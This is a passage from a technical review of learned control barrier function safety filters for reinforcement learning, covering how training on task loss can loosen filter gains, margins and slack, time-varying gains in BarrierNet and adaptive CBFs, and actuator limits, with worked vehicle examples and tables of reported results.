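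In the simplest test, a machine controlled through its acceleration must stay between -1 and +1, but earns the most reward at -2 and +2, which the filter forbids. The learned filter kept every run safe when the starting state made safety possible. The return (total reward) was -220.6, compared with -219.4 for an analytically optimal controller.

Two filters with fixed gains did worse. Both are designed as if the machine could set its speed directly, although its acceleration cannot exceed 1. With a gain of 0.5, 99.95% of runs were safe, but the return was only -241.4. Raising the gain to 3 improved the return to -187.5, but no run was safe. As in the example of the vehicle and the wall, following the speed limit alpha h requires braking at alpha² h. With a gain of 3, the required braking exceeds the machine's limit whenever the machine is more than 0.11 from the boundary.

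### Does the filter have to learn together with the policy?

Zhang and colleagues also took the finished filter, froze it and trained a new policy through it. A third version trained the policy without taking the filter's corrections into account. They ran all three on the first machine and on a simulated car that earns reward for driving in a circle:

| Training | Machine: return | Machine: safe runs | Car: return | Car: safe runs |
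|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and policy together | -220.6 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| New policy, finished filter frozen | -221.1 | 99.98% | 18.5 | 100% |
| Policy ignores the corrections | -230.5 | 97.5% | 9.0 | 98.4% |

Freezing the filter made almost no difference. For the car, the gap of 0.7 is within the variation between training runs. The improvement came from training the policy with the filter's corrections in place, which more than doubled the car's return. Li and colleagues also train only the policy, through a filter with fixed parameters, and these results suggest that this approach loses little once a good filter exists.

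However, the frozen filter had been trained alongside a policy, using the states and controls that a reward-seeking policy produces, including unsafe ones. The experiment shows that a good filter can work with a new policy on the same task, but not that the filter could have become as good without being trained alongside a policy.

The filter's safety also depends on the maximum value of λ, which Zhang and colleagues set by hand. When they cut this maximum to a quarter, the share of safe runs on the first machine fell from 100% to 0.01%. For the car it fell to 95%. Halving the maximum worked nearly as well as the original setting, and doubling it kept all runs safe but slightly lowered the return. Similarly, the linear penalty on slack works only above a certain weight. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter has no formal guarantee because λ is limited and learning introduces errors.

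### A humanoid near people

The largest test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to stay out of areas representing nearby people. Zhang and colleagues compared their filter with a fixed-gain barrier filter that corrects the robot's walking velocity. The policy used with the fixed-gain filter was trained without it, so the comparison changes both the filter and whether the policy trained with it.

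In one task, the robot received a push at the start of each run. The learned filter kept 85.5% of runs safe, compared with 84.5% for the best fixed gain and 21.5% without a filter. Its return was lower, 80 against 116, because the robot let itself fall away from the protected area instead of trying to keep its balance. In runs where every method failed, the robot went an average of 0.153 m into the area with the learned filter, compared with 0.165 to 0.175 m with the fixed gains. The team also showed the robot falling away from obstacles in the real world, but did not collect safety statistics for those runs.

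In the other task, the robot only had to walk at a given velocity:

| Filter | Safe runs | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Fixed, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| Fixed, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Fixed, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Fixed, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| Learned filter and policy | 99.95% | 2,365 |

The learned filter was as safe as the safest fixed gains and reduced the robot's return by only 3% compared with using no filter. It improved only slightly on a fixed gain of 1, with about 2 unsafe runs out of 4,096 instead of 12 and almost the same return.

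Raising the fixed gain from 1 to 5 increased the return by less than half a percent but led to about 200 more unsafe runs. Training on return alone would select 5 from these four gains.

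## Whether task training makes the filter less cautious

When Zhang and colleagues raised the fixed gain of the walking humanoid's filter, both the return and the number of unsafe runs went up. Training on reward could push a filter the same way. The return can rise because the filter stops forbidding safe controls, which makes it less conservative, or because it starts to allow controls that lead to a negative h, which makes it less safe. We therefore can't tell from a higher return alone which change has happened.

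The score can help show whether a filter is cautious enough if the best safe score is known, but for most tasks nobody knows it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that a policy trained on reward alone, with every action filtered, can still converge to the best safe behaviour. This requires a sufficiently permissive filter, as Kushwaha and Biron (2026) note in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*. If a filter already blocks only the actions that make a violation unavoidable, loosening it can raise the best achievable score only by permitting violations. In the simplest test by Zhang and colleagues, the filter with a gain of 3 outscored the optimal safe controller. No safe controller could have done that on average, and none of the runs with that filter were safe.

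### Why the gradient favors a looser filter

When the filter overrides the policy, the corrected control lies exactly on the edge of the allowed set. Loosening the constraint moves the edge, and the control with it, towards the nominal control. Let ∇ℓ be the gradient of a one-step task loss with respect to the control. If the constraint loosens by a small amount ε, the loss changes by

-ε (L_g h ∇ℓ) / ||L_g h||².

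Loosening the barrier inequality reduces the task loss whenever the task would benefit from a control that lowers h faster. Raising the gain, reducing the margin and lowering the penalty on slack all loosen this inequality, so gradient descent on the task loss favors all three.

In this example, the vehicle that controls its own speed has its goal at the wall. The loss is the squared distance to the goal after 0.1 s, (h - 0.1u)². The vehicle is 4 m from the wall, the policy commands 4 m/s, and the filter has a gain of 0.5, a margin of 0.5 and no slack.

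| Change to the filter | Speed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 m/s | 14.82 |
| Raise the gain to 0.6 | 1.9 m/s | 14.52 |
| Reduce the margin to 0.4 | 1.6 m/s | 14.75 |
| Allow slack, with a quadratic penalty of weight 9 | 1.75 m/s | 14.63 |
| Allow slack, with weight 4 | 2 m/s | 14.44 |

Every change that loosens the filter lowers the loss. This also holds at any other distance where the filter intervenes, as long as the vehicle does not overshoot the goal within the step.

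The argument assumes that the policy already steers towards the goal. If an untrained policy drives at the wall while the goal lies behind the vehicle, a stricter filter reduces the loss, so the gradient lowers the gain. Training therefore tends to loosen the filter mainly when the policy has already learned the task.

### Which parameters can let the vehicle through

The gradient loosens the constraint through all these parameters, but they affect safety differently. Suppose the vehicle starts 10 m from the wall, the policy always commands more speed than the filter allows, and the loss is the squared distance to the goal, integrated over 8 seconds. The goal is still at the wall, but the simulation does not stop the vehicle there.

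With no margin, the loss is very close to 50/alpha, so gradient descent keeps raising the gain, alpha. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 lowers the loss from 100 to 25 and weakens the slope from -200 to -12.5. The vehicle's distance from the wall, 10e^(-alpha t), still remains positive for every finite gain. The gain multiplies h, which is zero at the wall, so it has no effect on the constraint there. As long as the model is exact, the brakes are strong enough and the filter acts continuously, training the gain makes the filter less conservative without making it unsafe.

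The margin d works differently. With the gain fixed at 0.5, the vehicle settles at a distance of d/0.5 from the wall. Reducing d from 0.5 to 0 only removes unnecessary caution, because the vehicle then approaches the wall instead of stopping 1 m short of it. But the slope of the loss is still 38.5 at d = 0, so gradient descent continues to negative margins. The loss reaches its minimum of about 82 at d = -0.95. With that margin, the vehicle crosses the wall after 3.7 s and ends the run 1.7 m beyond it.

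The negative margin lowers the loss because it makes the vehicle approach the goal at the wall faster. Over 8 seconds, this reduces the loss by more than the overshoot past the wall increases it. Task training can therefore make a filter allow unsafe states even if the loss never rewards them.

Slack with a quadratic penalty has the same flaw, since it lets the vehicle move into the wall at a speed that increases as the penalty weight falls. A trainable barrier function also has this flaw if training can shift its zero. A neural class-K function is like the gain in this respect only if the filter subtracts the network's value at zero. Without that subtraction, a network with N(0) = 0.5 acts like a margin of -0.5.

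Under the ideal premises, the system can't cross h = 0 because of the first gain (p1) or the last gain in a chain of constraints, or because of a decay rate of at most 1. Raising p1 enlarges the protected set, but that set always lies inside h ≥ 0. Sabouni and colleagues state that making the class-K function's parameters trainable preserves forward invariance. This is correct for positive gains under these premises, but it does not extend to margins or slack.

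### Why gains do not always rise

Ma and colleagues tested whether every task loss drives the gain up for as long as training lasts, as the one-step argument might suggest. For the robot controlled through the fourth derivative of its position, they multiplied all four learned gains by 3 or by 0.5 after training and ran the robot again.

| Gains | Loss |
|---|---|
| Half the learned values | 37.9 |
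| Learned values | 33.9 |
| Three times the learned values | 65.9 |

Tripling the learned gains nearly doubled the loss, while halving them raised it by 12%. Tripling is a bigger change than halving, which explains part of the difference. In a chain of four, the coefficient of h in the constraint is the product of the gains, so tripling multiplies it by 81 and halving divides it by 16. The learned gains did better than both alternatives, so the loss did not simply fall as the gains rose. This is a single comparison with two scale factors, and Ma and colleagues do not report how close the robot came to the obstacle in each case.

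A likely reason is that the loss covers the whole run. Sabouni and colleagues explain that a steep class-K function lets the system approach the boundary faster, but the constraint then becomes active only near the boundary and requires a large control effort. A robot that responds through four integrations cannot turn quickly, so a late, abrupt correction can send it on a long detour. Ma and colleagues' loss formula also uses the robot's full state, which includes its position, speed and acceleration. If they computed it that way, abrupt corrections also raised the loss directly.

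An explicit price on effort can stop the gain from rising even for the vehicle at the wall. Add r times the squared speed to the squared distance. Over a long run from a distance h0, the loss is then

h0² (1 + r alpha²) / (2 alpha),

which has its minimum at alpha = 1/√r. With r = 4 the best gain is 0.5. From 10 m the loss is 200 with that gain and 425 with a gain of 2, so training that starts at 2 makes the filter stricter. But the price of effort alone sets this optimum. It would be the same if the obstacle were a concrete wall or a painted line.

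Discounting, which gives later penalties less weight, can raise or lower the gain. With r = 1, the best gain in this example is 1 without discounting. It falls to 0.62 if the weight of future penalties shrinks at a rate of 1 per second, because the penalty for speed is immediate and the benefit comes later. Discounting favors a higher gain when the penalty for driving fast comes late. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step of 0.1 s, a collision 5 s ahead counts for only 7.7% of its full penalty, so training does less to discourage a fast approach.

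Sabouni and colleagues define the penalty for a violation as infinite, so discounting cannot reduce it. In practice, a learning algorithm needs a finite penalty, which affects training only when violations occur. If the filter prevents every collision in the simulator, the penalty never appears in the loss, so it does nothing to preserve extra caution for events that the simulator leaves out.

A higher gain can be safer. *Recursive Feasibility Guided Optimal Parameter Adaptation of Differential Convex Optimization Policies* (Parwana and Panagou, 2021) describes a car between two vehicles, where the one behind moves at speed 1 and the one in front at a lower speed c. The gap between the two vehicles is 1 unit long at the start, and the filter has one barrier constraint for each vehicle. In continuous time, with c = 0.3 and the same gain for both constraints, no control satisfies both once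 the gap is shorter than 0.7 divided by the gain. This happens after 0.43 time units with a gain of 1, after 0.93 with a gain of 2 and after 1.23 with a gain of 5. The gap closes after 1.43 time units, so the strictest filter, with a gain of 1, runs out of allowed controls first, while the car still has room.

Parwana and Panagou train the gains by gradient descent on a reward summed over a whole run. They restrict each update to directions that keep the QP solvable, because an ordinary gradient step might make it unsolvable.

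### When the policy takes over the caution

Training also stops changing the gain alpha when the policy slows down by itself. In the effort example with r = 4, suppose the policy commands a speed of k h and the filter allows speeds up to alpha h. The vehicle drives at the smaller of the two speeds, so the loss depends only on the smaller of k and alpha. Training can stop once that smaller number is 0.5, whatever the other one is. If k reaches 0.5 first, alpha stays at its current value, which may be far above 0.5. So when the gain stops changing, the filter may no longer be limiting the policy's speed.

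To measure how much caution the policies themselves had learned, Kushwaha and Biron trained policies for simulated quadrotors (drones with four rotors) through a barrier filter, with a penalty on the size of its corrections, and then switched the filter off. The policies then violated constraints that the filter had protected in at most 2.1% of episodes on average on any task, and the rate for the worst single policy was 4%. In *CBF-RL*, a policy trained with both a filter and a safety term in its reward still reached its goal without the filter, but a policy trained with only the filter performed markedly worse without it.

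This learned caution extended only to the quantities that the filter constrained. In two tasks with a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, Kushwaha and Biron's filter did not constrain some quantities that the benchmark limits, such as horizontal speed. Their policies broke some limit on 6.3% and 12.6% of steps, about as often as policies trained with no safety measures. Policies penalized directly for every violation broke limits on 0% of steps but earned lower returns. Training for reward used the freedom left by the missing constraints, and one would expect it to use up an unprotected safety margin in the same way.

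### Evidence from training runs

No published study appears to have tracked the learned gains, the lowest value of h and the violation rate together while training a barrier filter on a task loss. None appears to report directly that such training drove the gains to unsafe values. The claim that task training makes filters dangerously aggressive therefore rests on the sign argument and on indirect evidence.

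None of the existing studies reports how the filter's parameters changed during training. Chen and colleagues start alpha at 5 and constrain it to stay positive, but do not give its value after training. Ma and colleagues report losses but not the gains that produced them. In the BarrierNet paper, Xiao and colleagues plot how the gains vary during a run of the trained controller, but not how they changed from one training step to the next.

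The experiments by Dzhumageldyev and colleagues come closest to testing this, and their results are mixed. With moving obstacles, training lowered the decay rate for the obstacle the robot had been hitting, which made the filter stricter. This is compatible with the sign argument, because the loss heavily penalized slack and the untrained controller relied on slack to get through. The recurrent network lowered its rate less sharply than the ordinary network did, and its robot passed closer to the obstacle.

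A filter can also become less cautious in operation while its trained parameters stay almost the same. In the test with one fixed obstacle, training changed mainly the terminal cost. The decay rate that the planner used still rose sharply near the obstacle, because the robot's higher speed required a looser constraint. Someone tracking only the filter's trained parameters would have missed this.

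If training had also lowered P, the penalty weight on deviations of the decay rate from its reference value, the planner could have loosened the constraint even more freely. But the rate could not have exceeded 1, so the constraint would have kept its full strength at h = 0. A trained slack weight has no such limit and could weaken the constraint even at h = 0.

Kushwaha and Biron document a related kind of drift, in which the policy changes but the filter does not. Their filter predicts the machine's motion with a model fitted to data. They set its margin to cover about 95% of the prediction errors recorded under one policy, then trained new policies on reward. For policies that flew a quadrotor along a three-dimensional path, the same margin typically covered only 31% of the errors. The lowest coverage was 3% on any quadrotor task and 0.2% on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

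Coverage fell as the new policies' actions deviated from the original policy's. On two quadrotor tasks, the rank correlation between this deviation and coverage was -0.90 and -0.80. Although the margin had not shrunk, it protected much less than before because training had led the machine into situations where the model was inaccurate. Fitting the model to better data solved most of the problem for the quadrotors, but not for the runners.

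In the HalfCheetah and Walker simulations, the filter enforces a speed limit, but the reward favors speed. The table shows how often the trained policies broke that limit.

| Margin during training | Walker: steps over the limit | HalfCheetah: steps over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at its original value | 31.9% | 72.3% |
| Adjusted to observed prediction errors | 2.4% | 0.0% |

The adjusted margin grows whenever a prediction error exceeds it and shrinks slightly otherwise, so it covers 95% of errors in the long run. Because the adjustment doesn't use the reward, the margin can change during training without the bias that a task loss would introduce.

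The Walker and HalfCheetah policies also stayed close to the limit. With the adjusted margin, Walker was within one margin of the constraint on 69% of steps and HalfCheetah on 99%, compared with at most 3% for the quadrotors. Any loosening of the margin would quickly cause violations for a runner that spends nearly all its time near the limit, while a small prediction error rarely matters for a quadrotor that flies far from its limits.

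Kushwaha and Biron also counted violations during training itself. On a path-following task for a quadrotor in a vertical plane, they counted 5.7 per 1,000 steps with the filter, 13.8 with a method that penalizes violations, and 24.5 with one that adjusts the penalty automatically. These results support using a filter during training, but they leave open what happens when its gains are also trained on the task, because the designers had fixed its decay rates.

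### What the caution was for

Many researchers train the filter to make it less cautious. Xiao and colleagues introduced BarrierNet because hand-designed filters can keep a system much further from obstacles than necessary. *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) makes the same case for gains that change during a run. In its simulations, robots passed closer to the boundary when they relaxed their gains towards robots they had reason to trust than when their gains were fixed. Its analysis still guaranteed safety, so the extra distance under fixed gains has no benefit if the model is exact.

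The extra distance may, however, have been compensating for errors that the model leaves out. Suppose the filter acts on a distance reading that is 0.3 s old, and the vehicle again starts 10 m from the wall and drives as fast as the filter allows. The vehicle never touches the wall with a gain of 0.5, but with a gain of 2 it goes 1.2 m past the wall before turning back. Both gains would appear safe in a simulator without the delay, and the task loss would favor the higher one.

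A low gain does not protect against every kind of error, however. If a steady wind pushes the vehicle towards the wall at 0.2 m/s, the vehicle eventually settles 0.4 m past the wall with a gain of 0.5, but only 0.1 m past it with a gain of 2. This is because the higher gain makes the filter push back harder once h is negative. But the vehicle takes 6.5 s to reach the wall with the lower gain and 2.3 s with the higher one, so a 5-second test would make the lower gain look safer.

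The merging cars in the BarrierNet paper fit this pattern. Between control updates, only the cars that learned from the optimal expert came closer than the required gap. The others learned from a more cautious expert to keep extra distance, which was enough to make up for an error that the theory ignores.

*Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a learned model may be overconfident about parameters or states that were rare in its training data. It argues that this can do more harm than conservatism, because an invalid parameter directly changes which controls the filter allows. If a policy makes the same kind of error, the filter can still correct its controls.

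The humanoid that received a push at the start of each run shows how little a task score may reveal about the value of caution. Zhang and colleagues tested four fixed gains with the same policy:

| Fixed gain | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115.5 | 84.5% |
| 0.1 | 116.3 | 83.4% |
| 1 | 117.1 | 78.6% |
| 5 | 115.5 | 60.1% |

The returns differ by less than 2%, which could be chance, while the share of safe runs falls by 24 percentage points. The task rewarded a higher gain when the robot was only walking, but here it neither rewards nor penalizes one. A gain trained on this return could therefore drift from 0 to 5 without visibly changing the score.

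## Gains that change while the system moves

Training changes a filter's gains between runs. BarrierNet also changes them during a run, because its network computes new gains from each observation. Whether the safety guarantee still holds when the gains change during a run depends on the relative degree and, in a chain of constraints, on which gain changes.

### Why a single gain may vary

With relative degree one, the constraint with a varying gain is h' ≥ -alpha(t)h. Integrating it from time 0 to time t gives

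h(t) ≥ h(0) exp(-∫ alpha(s) ds).

The exponential is positive whenever the integral is finite, so any gain with an upper limit keeps h positive, however abruptly the gain changes. If the vehicle that controls its own speed starts 10 m from the wall and always drives as fast as the filter allows, a gain of 2 for one second and 0.5 for two seconds brings it to 0.5 m from the wall, whichever gain comes first.

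The upper limit on the gain matters because, without it, a vehicle can drive into the wall at a constant 4 m/s and satisfy the constraint until impact. This happens if the gain follows 4/h, which is 0.4 at 10 m, 4 at 1 m and 40 at 10 cm. In their 2020 work on adaptive gains, Xiao and colleagues proved that every motion that keeps h positive satisfies the constraint for some choice of varying gains. Unlimited gains therefore remove the conservatism of a fixed gain, but the constraint then rules out none of these motions. A sigmoid scaled to a maximum of 4 would make this vehicle slow down over the last metre.

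BarrierNet's merging cars belong to this case, so the fall in their learned gain did not affect the guarantee. The same argument applies to the last gain in any chain if h is replaced by the last function before the control appears. Methods that train only the last gain, such as the 2023 version of BarrierNet for non-affine systems, can therefore vary that gain within limits.

### The extra term in a chain

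With relative degree two, psi1 = h' + p1 h. If p1 varies, its own rate of change appears in the derivative:

psi1' = h'' + p1 h' + p1' h.

For the vehicle under acceleration control, the constraint psi1' + p2 psi1 ≥ 0 then becomes

u ≤ (p1 p2 + p1')h - (p1 + p2)v.

Lowering p1 lowers the speed limit v ≤ p1 h. If p1 falls by 0.2 per second when the vehicle is 10 m from the wall, the limit drops by an extra 2 m/s every second, so the vehicle has to brake 2 m/s² harder. Longer chains add more derivatives of the gains, so with relative degree three the constraint also contains p1'' and p2'.

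The BarrierNet paper includes p1' in the constraint for both of its navigation experiments, but Xiao and colleagues set it to zero. They justify this on the grounds that the computer solves the QP at discrete moments with the state held fixed. The gain is indeed constant within a time step, but it jumps at the next one, and psi1 changes by the size of the jump times h. Shorter time steps make the jumps smaller but more numerous, so the total change remains about the same.

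Without the extra term, the filter guarantees only that

psi1' ≥ -p2 psi1 + p1' h.

If p1 rises, the last term is positive and psi1 stays non-negative, so leaving the term out only reduces performance somewhat. If p1 falls while the vehicle is at its speed limit, psi1 can become negative, and the state leaves the protected set.

### How a more cautious filter can cause a crash

The following counterexample does not come from a published study. The vehicle is 1 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s, both gains are 2, and the policy always commands a higher speed than the filter allows. The vehicle is at its speed limit, so psi1 = 0, and the filter requires it to brake at 4 m/s². If the gains stay at 2, the distance is h = exp(-2t), so the vehicle never touches the wall.

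Now suppose that the network lowers both gains to 1 and the filter ignores the change. The speed limit at 1 m drops to 1 m/s, so the filter seems more cautious. But the braking it requires also drops, to 3 m/s². The formula for constant gains keeps a vehicle within its speed limit only if it is already within it, and this vehicle is now at twice the limit. With the constraint met exactly, h'' + 2h' + h = 0, which gives

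h = (1 - t)exp(-t).

The vehicle hits the wall after 1 s at 0.37 m/s.

BarrierNet's safety theorem requires Lipschitz continuous gains, so a sudden drop in the gains does not contradict it, but a gradual fall does. For example, the network could output 1 + h for both gains. This function is smooth, starts at 2, and falls towards 1 as the vehicle approaches the wall.

| Gains | Term p1' h | Braking required at the start | Result |
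|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay at 2 | Zero | 4 m/s² | Never reaches the wall |
| Both drop from 2 to 1 | Ignored | 3 m/s² | Hits the wall after 1 s at 0.37 m/s |
| Both equal 1 + h | Ignored | 4 m/s² | Hits the wall after 1.6 s at 0.1 m/s |
| Both equal 1 + h | Included | 6 m/s² | Never reaches the wall |

According to the theorem, BarrierNet guarantees safety if its gains are Lipschitz continuous. The gains in the third row are Lipschitz continuous, but the vehicle still crashes. The proof relies on Xiao and Belta's theorem for higher-order CBFs, in which the class-K functions are fixed. The proof can be repaired because the paper's general form of the constraint collects the remaining terms in an expression that can include the derivatives of the gains. If the filter computes those derivatives, the step-by-step argument from the last function in the chain back to h holds again.

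But the repaired theorem needs stronger premises. The first gain has to be differentiable, and a network with ReLU units is not differentiable at its kinks. The filter also needs the rate of change of every network input. In BarrierNet's planar navigation test, these inputs included the robot's heading and speed, which the controls change directly, so p1' contains the control. If the gains come from a camera image, the filter would need a prediction of how the image will change. The theorem also omits the condition that the starting state must lie inside every set of the chain. Whether the state meets this condition depends on the first gains that the network outputs.

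The robots avoided their obstacles in the runs shown in the BarrierNet paper. The missing term matters most when p1 falls quickly while the robot is close to its speed limit and still some distance from the obstacle. A robot with enough margin may never be affected.

### Keeping the gains fixed for a run

The simplest fix is to keep the gains constant during a run. The alpha-net of Ma and colleagues does this, so p1' is zero and the theorem for constant gains applies. In the counterexample, the network's lower bound on p1 is 2, so it could not have output a gain of 1.

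The disadvantage is that the filter cannot adapt to anything that happens later. If a new obstacle appears and the network computes new gains, the program has to treat the current state as a new start and recalculate the floors from it.

With relative degree two, a less restrictive rule would also work, in which p1 may rise up to some limit but never fall. By the inequality above, leaving p1' out of the filter is then safe. But the speed limit at a given distance could never become stricter during a run.

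### Letting the QP change the gains

In the adaptive CBFs of Xiao and colleagues, where the QP also chooses the rate ν = p1', the constraint for the vehicle is

u ≤ (p1 p2 + ν)h - (p1 + p2)v.

The constraint here accounts for the gain's rate of change, because the QP sets that rate itself. In the counterexample, if the QP lowers p1 at 1 per second, the vehicle has to brake at 5 m/s² instead of 4. A sudden drop would require infinite braking, so the QP cannot select one. The invariance proof treats the gains as part of the state, so whether it covers a given position and speed depends on the current gains.

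This flexibility takes more computation. For q controls and relative degree m, the QP has q + 2m - 1 variables instead of q, and the computing time grows roughly with the cube of that number. With one control and relative degree two, the QP has four variables instead of one and takes about 64 times the computing time. In a cruise control simulation, each step still took less than 0.01 s. The car's brakes weakened as it approached the vehicle ahead, and the adaptive filter kept finding a control where the filter with fixed gains could not.

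Xiao and colleagues also warn that the control can become less smooth if ν changes too quickly. Limiting ν would prevent this but also make the filter less able to adapt.

Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025) point out in *Auxiliary-Variable Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* that the method also leaves the designer with a lot to tune. With relative degree two, p1 needs both a cap and a target value, and it is not obvious how to choose either. Liu and co-authors consider the cap necessary because p1(t)h is no longer a class-K function of h once p1 varies. By the exponential bound, any finite cap is enough in continuous time. A lower cap helps when the computer holds the control constant between updates, because the vehicle then starts slowing down earlier.

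Their alternative is to keep the gain k1 fixed and multiply the barrier function by a positive variable a1 that changes over time. The first link of the chain then becomes

(a1 h)' + k1 a1 h = a1 (h' + (k1 + a1'/a1)h).

The effective gain is k1 + a1'/a1, so if a1 grows by 50% per second, the gain is 0.5 higher than k1. Integrating gives h(t) ≥ h(0)exp(-k1 t) a1(0)/a1(t), and this bound is positive as long as a1 is finite. The QP solves for the second derivative of a1 along with the control, so the constraint contains all the necessary terms.

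This removes the need for a cap and a target, but tuning is still needed because each auxiliary variable has to be kept positive by its own barrier constraints, which also have gains. The paper therefore adds a procedure that automatically adjusts the settings when it predicts a loss of safety or feasibility.

### Separating the gains from the control

In *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, Parwana and Panagou also treat the gains as extra states, but a separate rule determines how they change. They design p1'' instead of p1', so p1' is already known when the QP is set up, and the QP solves only for the control. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that this lets one design the control and the gain dynamics separately.

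The safety proof requires the gains to stay within a closed and bounded set. A single, steeper class-K function then covers every gain in the set, which generalizes the exponential bound for relative degree one. Within this set the designer can use any rule for the gains, even a heuristic one, and an algorithm corrects its output when necessary. In a computer that updates the gains at intervals, the correction for the vehicle is

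p1 = max(c v/h, p1_desired),

where c is a constant of at least 1, and v and h are the predicted speed and distance at the next update.

In the counterexample, v/h is 2 while the vehicle stays at its speed limit, so a desired gain of 1 would have no effect. The gain can fall only after the vehicle slows relative to its distance from the wall. An adaptive CBF, by contrast, can lower the gain immediately and make the vehicle brake harder to match it.

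The floor alone does not make the vehicle safe. If the vehicle approaches the wall at constant speed, v/h grows without limit and so does the gain, as in the example with a gain of 4/h. Parwana and Panagou therefore count a simulated run as a failure if h reaches zero, where the gain becomes infinite.

They also tested the method on cruise control. A car travelling at 20 m/s started 100 m behind a vehicle that was moving at 10 m/s and slowing down. With gains fixed at 0.5 and 0.7, the QP became infeasible before the end of the 50-second run. With varying gains, the car completed the run while keeping the minimum distance. Only the last gain of the distance constraint changed, rising from 0.7 as the car approached its braking limit and returning to 0.7 afterwards. The constraint does not contain the derivative of that gain, so the experiment supports varying the last gain but does not test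 the handling of p1'.

### A theorem for gains that depend on the state

None of these remedies lets a network recompute every gain directly from the current state, as BarrierNet does. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, prove that this can be safe. Their theorem keeps the derivatives of the gains in the constraint and assumes that the system starts inside every set of the chain. For a chain of relative degree m, it also requires

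L_g L_f^(m-2-i) p_i = 0 for i = 1, ..., m - 2.

The expression L_f^k p_i is the k-th derivative of the gain due to drift alone, and L_g measures how strongly the control affects the next derivative. The condition keeps the control out of every function in the chain except the last. If the control appeared earlier, the filter could not use the usual construction, in which a single linear constraint on u protects all the sets.

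With relative degree three, the condition reduces to L_g p1 = 0, so p1 must not depend on anything the control changes directly. For example, if a robot's control sets the rate of change of its acceleration, p1 may depend on position and speed but not on acceleration, while p2 and p3 may depend on all three.

For longer chains, the formula sets a weaker condition than the text of the theorem, which requires every derivative up to psi_(m-1) to be independent of the control. With relative degree four, the formula restricts how the control enters p1'' but not how it enters p1'. A designer should therefore follow the text and check every derivative.

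With relative degree two, there is no i to which the condition applies, so p1 may depend on the whole state, including the speed. For example, if p1 = 1 + v for the vehicle approaching the wall, the derivative of p1 contains the acceleration u, and the control enters the constraint as -(1 - h)u. At 1 m from the wall this term is zero, so braking does not help meet the constraint. Further away the sign is reversed, and the vehicle can satisfy the constraint by accelerating towards the wall, because its speed limit rises with its speed. The theorem still holds in this example, but only as long as the QP has a solution.

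A first gain that depends only on position avoids the problem. In their first experiment, where all constraints have relative degree two, Liu and colleagues give the network that computes the gains only the robot's position. The derivative p1' is then the gradient of p1 times the robot's velocity. Automatic differentiation can compute this gradient, and the control keeps its usual coefficient in the constraint. But the gain cannot respond to speed, so a robot 1 m from an obstacle has the same p1 whether it is moving at 0.1 m/s or 5 m/s. Even so, Liu and colleagues' trained controllers satisfied the task by a wider margin with varying gains than with gains fixed for each run.

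In their proof of feasibility, they also mention gains that stay constant within each time step, which makes the derivative terms zero. BarrierNet's navigation experiments used the same simplification, but the safety guarantee then does not cover jumps in the gains between steps. With relative degree two, a filter that uses this simplification has to check at each update that the new p1 is at least -h'/h, and raise it if it is not.

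## Actuator limits and constraints that cannot be met

Raising p1 brings more states into the protected set, but in some of them the vehicle is moving so fast that the filter requires more braking than it can produce. The QP then has no solution, and the invariance theorem no longer applies.

### Speeds the brakes cannot handle

Suppose the vehicle can accelerate and brake at up to 5 m/s² and is 10 m from the wall. The protected set allows speeds up to v = p1 h. At that speed psi1 is zero, so p2 has no effect, and the vehicle has to brake at p1² h to stay in the set.

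With p1 = 2, the speed limit at 10 m is 20 m/s, and staying inside the set requires braking at 40 m/s². Braking at 5 m/s², the vehicle needs 40 m to stop from that speed, so it hits the wall. With p1 = 0.7, the limit is 7 m/s, the required braking is 4.9 m/s², and the vehicle can stop within 4.9 m.

*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) distinguishes candidate CBFs from valid ones. A candidate is any smooth function that is negative at every unsafe state. It becomes valid only when someone shows that the real actuators can satisfy the constraint everywhere in its safe set. A training step that changes the gain p1 produces a new candidate, so a proof for the old gain does not apply to it.

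### The range of usable gains

Suppose the vehicle starts 10 m from the wall at 5 m/s. This state is in the protected set only if p1 is at least 0.5, which is the lower bound the alpha-net would compute. Inside the set, the required braking is p1 v - p2 psi1, which never exceeds p1² h. With maximum braking of 5 m/s², the brakes are therefore strong enough at every protected state within 10 m of the wall if p1 is at most √(5/10), or about 0.71, whatever the value of p2.

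| Starting speed at 10 m | Lowest p1 | Highest p1 | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.9 m |
| 5 m/s | 0.5 | 0.71 | 2.5 m |
| 7 m/s | 0.7 | 0.71 | 4.9 m |
| 8 m/s | 0.8 | 0.71 | 6.4 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.0 | 0.71 | 10 m |

At 8 m/s the lower limit is already above the upper one, although the vehicle could still stop with 3.6 m to spare. This happens because the linear class-K function makes the speed limit proportional to distance, whereas the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. A square-root function, v ≤ √(10h), would require 5 m/s² at every distance, which is exactly the brakes' limit. But its slope is infinite at the wall, so it is not smooth enough for a chain of constraints. The ReLU networks with non-negative weights described earlier also could not represent it.

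Training on a task loss can easily push p1 out of this range. If p2 is high and the policy always commands more speed, the vehicle soon drives at its speed limit, and the squared distance to the wall, integrated over the run, is about 50/p1. At p1 = 0.65, the slope of this loss is about -118, so a single gradient step with a learning rate of 0.001 raises p1 to 0.77. A sigmoid scaled to a maximum of 0.71 would keep p1 in range, but only for starts within 10 m of the wall, because the upper limit drops to 0.35 for a start 40 m away.

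A gain above the range does not always cause a crash. With both gains at 1, a vehicle that starts 10 m from the wall at 5 m/s and drives as fast as the filter allows never has to brake harder than 1.8 m/s². But with p1 = 2 and p2 = 10, the filter lets the vehicle accelerate at first. After 0.75 s, the vehicle is 4.8 m from the wall at 8.4 m/s, and the filter starts to require braking harder than 5 m/s². Even at full braking, the vehicle hits the wall at 4.8 m/s.

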